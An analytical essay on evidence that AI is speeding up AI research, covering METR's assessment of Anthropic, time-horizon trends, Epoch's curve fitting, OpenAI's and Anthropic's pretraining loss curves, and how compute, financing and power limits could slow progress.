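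METR's work had other limits. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. Anthropic therefore had reasons to care how the result would look, but METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions.

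### Has Anthropic passed its own threshold?

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report described the research speedup from AI as significant but below a factor of 2. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also said that a speedup above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

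The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic has a policy that uses 2 as a threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic recognises "dramatic acceleration" when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

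Whether Cotra is right depends on how one reads the second condition. If AI only has to be a plausible main cause, METR's central estimate of about 2x is enough. If AI alone has to double the pace, causing 80% of the acceleration is not enough. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

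Neither view implies that progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. That depends on how much each further gain in AI capability speeds up research.

Some forecasters had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Mowshowitz is not surprised by the result and suspects that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published scores. METR's remark about multiple interpretations is a reason to be cautious about that inference.

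### Could something other than AI explain the acceleration?

Alternatively, a single model family may have produced a one-time jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and that progress might slow again once compute returns to its trend. Todd similarly wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was one data point and might have resulted from an unusually large increase in training compute.

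A one-time jump should have less effect on the estimated speedup as newer models appear. Suppose a laboratory normally gains 10 points a year, and one large model adds 8 extra points. After a year it has gained 18 points, an apparent speedup of 1.8x. After two years it has gained 28 points instead of 20, and the apparent speedup has fallen to 1.4x.

The data from internal models are evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz concedes that with public models alone, Mythos could be described as a step up, with the same slope before and after. With the unreleased models added, the later scores keep climbing along the steeper line, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7x to 1.9x. That difference is well within the margin of error, so it is not evidence that the acceleration is speeding up, but a single jump would have lowered the estimate. The compute version of the explanation is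 weaker still, because METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Reinforcement learning is harder to rule out as an explanation for the recent speedup. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, calculated that time horizons were growing about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

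If a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for reinforcement learning and 99 for pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 83%, and the one after that makes it 5.5 times as large. Reinforcement learning compute can therefore grow rapidly at first with little effect on the total, but that growth soon becomes unsustainable. The early growth could produce a year or two of unusually fast progress even if AI systems did nothing to speed up research.

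METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, since a company can shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total grows as usual. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, when a gain from reinforcement learning would be expected to appear. The unreleased models are some evidence against reinforcement learning as the main cause, because the faster pace had lasted until October 2026 with no sign of the predicted slowdown. METR saw how Anthropic divided its training compute but published no separate figures for each stage of training, so outsiders can't test the explanation further.

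The index might also overstate the gains. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally. Testing unreleased models doesn't resolve this, because Anthropic scores them on the same benchmarks, and its models are already close to the maximum score on many of them. Independent measurements would help, though the choice of comparison matters a lot, as the estimate dropped to 1.4x when METR included other developers. However, OpenAI's pretraining loss has also been falling faster since early 2026, so a quirk in Anthropic's scoring is unlikely to explain all of the gains.

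METR also raises the possibility that the period before October 2025 was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% higher than its pace in those 19 months, the 1.9x figure falls to 1.5x.

A single jump therefore looks unlikely, and reinforcement learning probably contributed. The evidence supports a real acceleration at Anthropic, with AI as a major cause, but it doesn't justify treating the 80% figure as a measurement.

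### Can AI choose what to work on?

Most of the gains so far come from AI carrying out work that people have specified. Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude can also judge what to do next. It found 129 moments in real working sessions from January to March 2026 when a person took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the person had chosen the better step.

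Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. In another 127 cases, where the person's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

A model that wins 64% of the time when people make bad decisions is still far from replacing a researcher. If it won 20% of the time when they make good ones, it would win more than half the time overall only if more than about two-thirds of their decisions were bad. If one in ten were bad, it would win about 24% of the time. A model could still help by catching mistakes, but it would have to distinguish bad decisions from good ones, which the comparison did not test. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more informative than either level because the method stayed the same.

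Agents have done better on a whole project with a clear score. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

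AI has done less well at deciding what is worth measuring. METR found that none of the evaluations AI systems designed were useful to its staff. Designing an evaluation resembles research that has no automatic score, so this failure may be better evidence about AI's judgement than the success on the safety problem. METR also found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers there described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon.

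Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research a great deal even if it lacks good research taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing a direction takes 5% of researchers' time and everything else becomes instant, Amdahl's law gives a 20-fold uplift. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research about five times as fast on the same compute. But that share may grow. Anthropic reports that human code review is already a bottleneck and that its employees now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

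## What can be learned by extending a trend line?

A forecaster can extend a line through past results without knowing how much AI contributes to research, because the line already reflects the combined effect of more chips, more staff, better data and better tools. The forecast fails if that combination changes, and the line alone can't show when that will happen.

### Choosing a scale and extending the line

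To extend a trend line, a forecaster chooses a measure of progress, finds a scale on which its history looks straight, and fits a line. The choice of scale can change the forecast more than the fitting does. Suppose a model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) is one hour, and a model released 14 months later has a horizon of four hours. On an ordinary scale the gain is three hours, so the forecast for 14 months after that is seven hours. On a logarithmic scale the gain is two doublings, so the forecast is 16 hours. Only a longer history can show which scale is better. For time horizons, the trend has been much straighter on the logarithmic scale.

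A straight line on that scale corresponds to the formula

horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t / T)

where T is the doubling time in months. The table extends two lines from a horizon of 16 hours. One uses the doubling time METR published in 2025, and the other uses its estimate from November 2026.

| Months ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
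| 6 | 29 hours | 51 hours |
| 12 | 53 hours | 161 hours |
| 18 | 95 hours | 512 hours |
| 24 | 172 hours | 1,625 hours |

After two years, the slower line reaches tasks that take a person about a month of full-time work, and the faster one reaches tasks that take more than nine months. The faster line reaches month-long tasks in just over a year. The two lines therefore differ less on when models will reach a given ability than on what models will be able to do on a given date.

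### How seven months became 3.6

Kwa and colleagues estimated the seven-month doubling time in 2025 from models going back to 2019. They noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but they had only six data points for that period. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks to its test set and removed some flawed ones. Its new estimates of the doubling time were about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for models from 2025 alone. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months.

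The November figure lies between the two January figures, so it is not evidence of a second acceleration during 2026. It also doesn't show which January figure was better, although the two lead to very different forecasts. Over two years, the horizon grows 64-fold if it doubles every four months and 256-fold if it doubles every three months.

The horizon gets harder to measure as it grows. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any task in the test set, so METR has to extrapolate its fitted curve to estimate it. Suppose the test set has 20 tasks of about 16 hours each, and that the odds of success fall at a typical rate as tasks get longer. A model that completes 15 of the 20 has an estimated horizon of about 57 hours. One more success raises the estimate by nearly 40%, to about 79 hours.

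Longer tasks would solve this problem, but someone has to do them first to measure how long they take. At $100 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $16,000 and takes a month, during which the models' horizon grows by about 21% on the recent trend. At that rate, models would outgrow a set of tasks four times as long as the current one in about seven months. METR could estimate task lengths without timing anyone, but errors in those estimates would carry over into the trend.

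### Testing curves on data they have not seen

A forecaster who suspects that a trend has sped up can fit a line with a bend in it. The bent line will always match the past at least as well as a straight one, because the forecaster has more numbers to adjust. In the discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a commenter objects that the forecaster can always use the extra number to match the last data point exactly. The bent line's close fit to the past is therefore weak evidence that the trend has sped up.

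Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a harder test, in which each curve has to predict the capabilities of models released after those it was fitted to. The paper compares eight curves: a single straight line, a line with at most one break, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and five curves that steepen continuously. Those five range from one that bends only slightly to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

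For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the researchers fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how badly each one predicted later models. They then added the remaining models one at a time, refitting the curves after each addition. Their main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff. To test whether a curve's best score was due to luck, they removed observations one at a time, or a tenth of the data at a time, and checked whether a different curve then scored best.

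They also applied the test to METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Progress sped up on the first three measures, and the pair of separate lines predicted them best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models on that benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up.

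The three measures that sped up are less independent than they look, because all of them depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Laboratories have worked hard on both subjects, and a program can check the answers. Epoch's result is good evidence of acceleration in that kind of work and much weaker evidence about anything else. The test also involves some hindsight, because nobody in early 2024 could have known that the useful division would be between reasoning models and other models.

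The date and size of the change are harder to determine. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model in Epoch's table, in September 2024, five months after the change in ECI scores. Early scores are uncertain enough to explain the mismatch. GPT-4's score of 126 has an uncertainty range of 115 to 133, which is larger than the gain from a year of recent progress.

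The speed-up could also have been temporary if it came from the rapid early growth of reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that such a boost, if it stopped soon, would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. That estimate now looks too low, because two years of doubling every 3.6 months put the horizon about 23 months ahead of the seven-month trend.

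### Why the shape of the curve remains unknown

The pair of lines did best overall, but several steepening curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. To see why this matters, suppose an index scores 100 in the first year, 108 in the second and 120 in the third. All four curves below pass exactly through those three points.

| Years after the first score | Line with a break | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbola |
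|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2.5 | 126 | 128 | 128 | 129 |
| 3 | 132 | 136 | 138 | 140 |
| 4 | 144 | 156 | 165 | 180 |
| 5 | 156 | 180 | 206 | 300 |

The hyperbola reaches infinity one year after the last row, but six months after the last observation, the four predictions are still within three points of one another. That is less than the uncertainty in one model's ECI score. Epoch gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152, for example, with a range from 149 to 157. Scoring the curves on the next six months can show that a straight line is wrong, but it can hardly distinguish between the steepening curves, which differ most over the following three years.

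More data will help only slowly, since a laboratory releases just a few major models a year. Meanwhile, a forecaster has to choose the shape of the trend line on other grounds, such as a growth model. Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That result depends on the assumption of compounding, but a line with a single break fits the same history without it.

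### Trends for single companies

Most trend lines follow the best model in the world, whichever company made it. Such a line can bend even if every company improves at a constant pace. Suppose one company scores 100 and gains 5 points a year, while another scores 90 and gains 10. The second overtakes the first after two years, and the top score then rises twice as fast as before.

nostalgebraist, in a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separated the ECI scores by company. The 2024 acceleration turned out to be mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up about twofold once, and the industry as a whole did not speed up fourfold. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later speed-up shouldn't be the same one that OpenAI had already gone through, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning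 for reasoning.

This is a serious alternative to METR's view that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. But the timing is a problem, because Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the date METR gives for the change. The alternative holds only if the faster pace came from greatly expanding reinforcement learning rather than from starting to use it.

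The choice of line matters here too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores with different selections of models. One version has a jump at Claude Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and it fits the points quite well. METR's line has no jump and a slope 1.9 times as steep, or about 29 points a year. The two lines are nearly the same over the past scores, but in dprkay's, part of the gain is a single jump that need not happen again. Over the next two years, METR's line adds about 58 points and dprkay's about 50.

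### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Benchmarks stop tracking progress once models score near the maximum, but pretraining loss doesn't depend on anyone writing harder questions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for AI companies and published OpenAI's figures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards training a better predictor of text as the main source of progress in AI, and most other techniques as ways to use the intelligence it produces.

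Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. The model reads the start of a text, such as "I really like", and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the results over the whole text. A loss of 0.69 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens is 50%.

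OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to average probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

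METR's Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one break to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model that also appears in the data.

The steepening is surprising because scaling laws predict that the line should flatten if compute grows at a steady rate and nothing else changes. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a roughly constant fraction of the loss that a model could still eliminate, so the absolute gains should shrink.

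The "seven times" figure is less certain than the change itself. Under the old slope, loss fell by roughly 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and early 2026, and about all of that fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that there was little further improvement for almost three years, with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 having nearly the same loss. Because the old slope is close to zero, small changes in its estimate produce large changes in the ratio. METR's estimates run from about four to ten times depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). For a forecast, the new rate of 0.156 a year is more useful than the ratio.

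Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate, but in about two years and nine months at the old one. The new rate is estimated from less than a year of models, so the forecast depends almost entirely on what caused the break.

### What caused the break?

One explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of research ideas. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, while its researchers kept finding better methods. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated ideas, and then trained several larger models in quick succession with compute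 it already had. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for another large training run of three or four months.

This is plausible given that loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and late 2026, when it reached 0.76. If OpenAI's methods and compute had improved steadily at that rate, but it had not managed to use the improvements in a new base model until 2026, the chart would show a long flat stretch and then a sudden drop. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025. The first part of the 2026 drop therefore only brought OpenAI's models back to a level they had already reached, though GPT-6.2 went well below it.

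gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. That seems fair, since the explanation needs nothing more exotic than a delay. But a backlog runs out. If loss is still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, two years of stored-up ideas will be a poor explanation.

AI assistance is another possible cause. By early 2026 it had become much more useful, and OpenAI was using far more of it. The timing of the break is consistent with this explanation, but also with the backlog. Pachocki expects AI to help more later, and thinks it could conceivably help bring about an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027.

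The measurement might also be responsible. Newer models may have trained on more code, which would lower their loss on OpenAI's code more than it improved them in general. Vladimir Ivanov found little sign of this in models whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, and the choice of text barely changed the results. OpenAI's training data might still differ from the data used for those models.

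Mowshowitz raises the subtler concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage of code takes 30 tokens with the old tokenizer and 27 with the new one. An old model with a loss of 0.90 per token has a total loss of 27 on the passage. If a new model predicts the passage equally well, its total loss is also 27, but its loss per token is 1.0. An uncorrected change could therefore hide real progress in 2024 and make the old line too flat. It would not explain a steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

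OpenAI could separate most of these explanations with data it probably already has.

| Explanation | What more data should show |
|---|---|
| A backlog of pretraining work | Small test models improved steadily in 2024 and 2025, and loss soon returns to a slower decline |
| Larger training runs | Loss plotted against training compute stays on the old curve |
| AI-assisted research | Loss at a fixed amount of compute keeps falling faster, mostly through ideas found in 2026 or later |
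| More code in the training data | Loss on other kinds of text fell much less |

Raschka wants to see the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would be the most useful addition. If the 2026 models lie on the old curve, OpenAI simply used more compute. If they lie below it, methods or data improved, and we would still need to find out when researchers made those improvements. Several causes probably contributed, and the chart would show how much each one did.

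### Anthropic's loss curve

A second company's data can help distinguish a change in the whole field from a problem at OpenAI. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

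METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This supports the backlog explanation for much of OpenAI's sharp break, because Anthropic, which had not stalled, shows a gentler one. A backlog doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all. AI assistance might explain that, and so might faster growth in Anthropic's pretraining compute.

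### Why loss alone is misleading

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers change a model a great deal after pretraining. Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on measures such as the ECI but hardly changed the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. That difference is more than a year of progress at the recent pace, and a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed it.

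Ivanov estimated how much progress doesn't show up in a model's loss. The analysis covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each one's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At the same loss, models scored 6.9 points higher for each year later they were released (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models were improving by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) would have happened at an unchanged loss. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models, which outsiders can't test in the same way.

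The relation between loss and capability could also change if companies limit loss. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on common limits for loss and other measures, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's objection that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Laboratories could also use the wait to find better ways to train. Under such limits, loss would flatten while capability continued to rise, and forecasters could no longer use a line fitted to data from before the agreement to estimate capability from loss.

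### Why capability scores did not break in 2026

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a change of trend in early 2026, although a sharp break in loss should have caused one if loss reflects something important about intelligence. The record ECI score rose 20 points, from 154 in November 2025 to 174 a year later. That is somewhat more than the 16.6 points a year that Epoch had estimated, but far short of a sevenfold acceleration.

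METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason in a December 5 note, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem or correct a mistake. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. The balance between the two abilities in OpenAI's models has changed over time. Both indices let models use as many tokens as they need, so the scores reflect the combined effect.

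Suppose a company's capability score rises 16 points a year. In 2025, 14 of those points might come from better use of tokens and 2 from lower loss, and in 2026, 5 might come from tokens and 11 from loss. Loss would depart sharply from its earlier trend even though the capability score kept rising at the same rate.

The note offers this as a possible explanation, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. A laboratory could test it fairly easily by limiting all its models to the same small number of output tokens. If the explanation is right, the scores should show a break in early 2026 much like the one in loss. If there is no such break, either the benchmarks don't measure what better pretraining adds, or the drop in loss matters less than it appears to.

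The forecast for 2027 depends on why gains from better use of tokens slowed. If those gains are running out, faster pretraining may only keep capability on its existing trend line. If they merely paused while OpenAI concentrated on pretraining, pretraining and token use could improve quickly at the same time, and capability would then rise faster than the straight line predicts.

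## What happens to a forecast if compute, money or staff grow more slowly?

Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that compute, spending and staff will keep growing as fast as they did in the years the line covers. The table gives recent growth rates from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), *Data Insights* and *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
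| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x |
| Cost of training them | 3.5x |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5x |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 1.7x |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x |

If spending grows 1.7x a year and each dollar buys 1.49x as much computing power as the year before, the computing power purchased grows about 2.5x a year, which matches the measured growth in chip sales. Frontier training runs have grown much faster because the leading laboratories raised their budgets faster than the industry as a whole. The laboratories can't do this indefinitely because they can't use more chips than exist.

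The 5x figure may also be out of date. Outsiders have had little information about the training compute of closed models since early 2025, and the largest training run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### A model that ties the time horizon to compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that experiments and training each keep a constant share of total compute. They modeled algorithmic progress with the Jones equation, using experimental compute as the only research input.

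The first assumption gives

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where γ is the elasticity of the horizon to training compute. In steady growth, efficiency grows at the rate of experimental compute multiplied by the returns to research. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + returns to research) × growth of compute

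Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, provided that γ stays constant. These rates are logarithmic, so halving growth of 4x a year gives 2x a year. A horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant because the horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. They also checked this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share methods. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude. But the check covered only two families, and most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. The line also levelled off slightly at the top.

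Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If staff keep growing 1.6x a year, as OpenAI's had, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If the same loss of investment also slows hiring, the cut is about 50% again. If staff numbers stopped rising but compute growth continued, horizon growth would fall by only 5 to 7%, by the same formula with labour at a third of research effort.

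### The projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues based their dates on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They project that a horizon of one month at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than it would on the simple trend.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more, because more of the growth they need happens after it begins. If growth halves two years from now, a milestone that was two years away still arrives on time, but one four years away takes six years and one six years away takes ten. The delays are much longer if the levelling off at the top of the line is real. In a version of the model that includes it, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

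The model's dates now look too late because it assumed that the time horizon would keep doubling every seven months. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a month of work in about a year, or in about two years if progress immediately slowed to half that pace. The model's proportional link between compute and the horizon is the part worth keeping, if it still holds.

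### When the model stops applying

Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, because it assumes that compute, not labour, limits research. The model stops applying if AI labour begins to drive progress on a fixed stock of chips.

The proportional link between compute growth and horizon growth may already be weakening. Time horizons have grown about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, so under this model compute growth should have doubled too. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Either labour, including AI labour, matters more than the model assumes, or reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost, in which case the old proportion could return.

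AI labour is growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had been doubling roughly every month. The industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6x. But agents run on chips, so a compute shortage would eventually slow the growth of AI labour too.

### When the leading laboratories run out of room

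In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, they reach about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows 2.5x a year, the more recent rate for chip sales, they reach that share within three.

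After that, the two companies' compute can grow only about as fast as chip production. To keep it growing 4x a year while chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 every year. AI capital spending is already approaching 1% of gross world product, and three years of such growth would take it to about 19%. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

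If compute grew more slowly, the leading laboratories could delay the effect on their largest models by giving final training runs a bigger share of their compute. That would leave less for experiments, and the delay would last only while the share for final training runs kept rising.

### Money

Spending has not slowed yet. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the five big companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than the projected $155.1 billion. But the consensus forecast in a Vanguard chart, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays nearly flat until 2030.

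Flat spending would still add a lot of compute, because chips improve and companies keep their old ones. If the world's stock of compute is growing 2.5x a year when spending levels off, it would grow 1.9x in the first year, 1.7x in the second and 1.6x in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. That is about half the original growth rate, so flat spending from 2027 would resemble the case where compute growth halves.

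Whether spending levels off depends partly on lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, most of it for Google-designed chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected loans but demanded 8.5% on another $4.5 billion that had no such protection. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

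This seems right for 2027, but it is a weak guide to 2029. Lenders are relying on revenue that has grown very fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). The five big companies were also on track to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in by the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*), so they too will depend more on borrowing. If revenue growth slowed, credit would probably tighten just when the laboratories needed more of it.

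### Power, permits and chips

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. The record power need of a single data centre has since been doubling every ten months. In November 2026 it was about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average, at a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

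The projects under construction point to slower growth. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as the largest planned, at 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That would double today's record in about 16 months. A gigawatt site usually takes two years to build, which leaves little time to finish a bigger one by then, although xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Total compute can still grow faster than the largest site, because companies can spread capacity over several sites and newer chips do more work per watt. Anthropic's new capacity with the cloud company Fluidstack, for example, is spread over five sites.

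Local opposition to data centres has the most effect when the delays it causes get longer each year. If planned capacity grows 2.5x a year and every site opens six months late, the laboratories have 37% less compute on any given date, but their compute still grows 2.5x a year. If the delay instead lengthens by three months each year, growth falls to about 2x. Blocking individual projects has less effect. The largest of Anthropic's five Fluidstack sites has 30% of their combined power, and losing it would set that capacity back by about five months at the same planned growth rate.

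Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* similarly argues that construction times will slow the growth of compute. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year between planning and use, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from 2030 to 2035. The forecast started from 2.2x annual growth in OpenAI's spending. The current figure is 3x, so the slowdown has not arrived.

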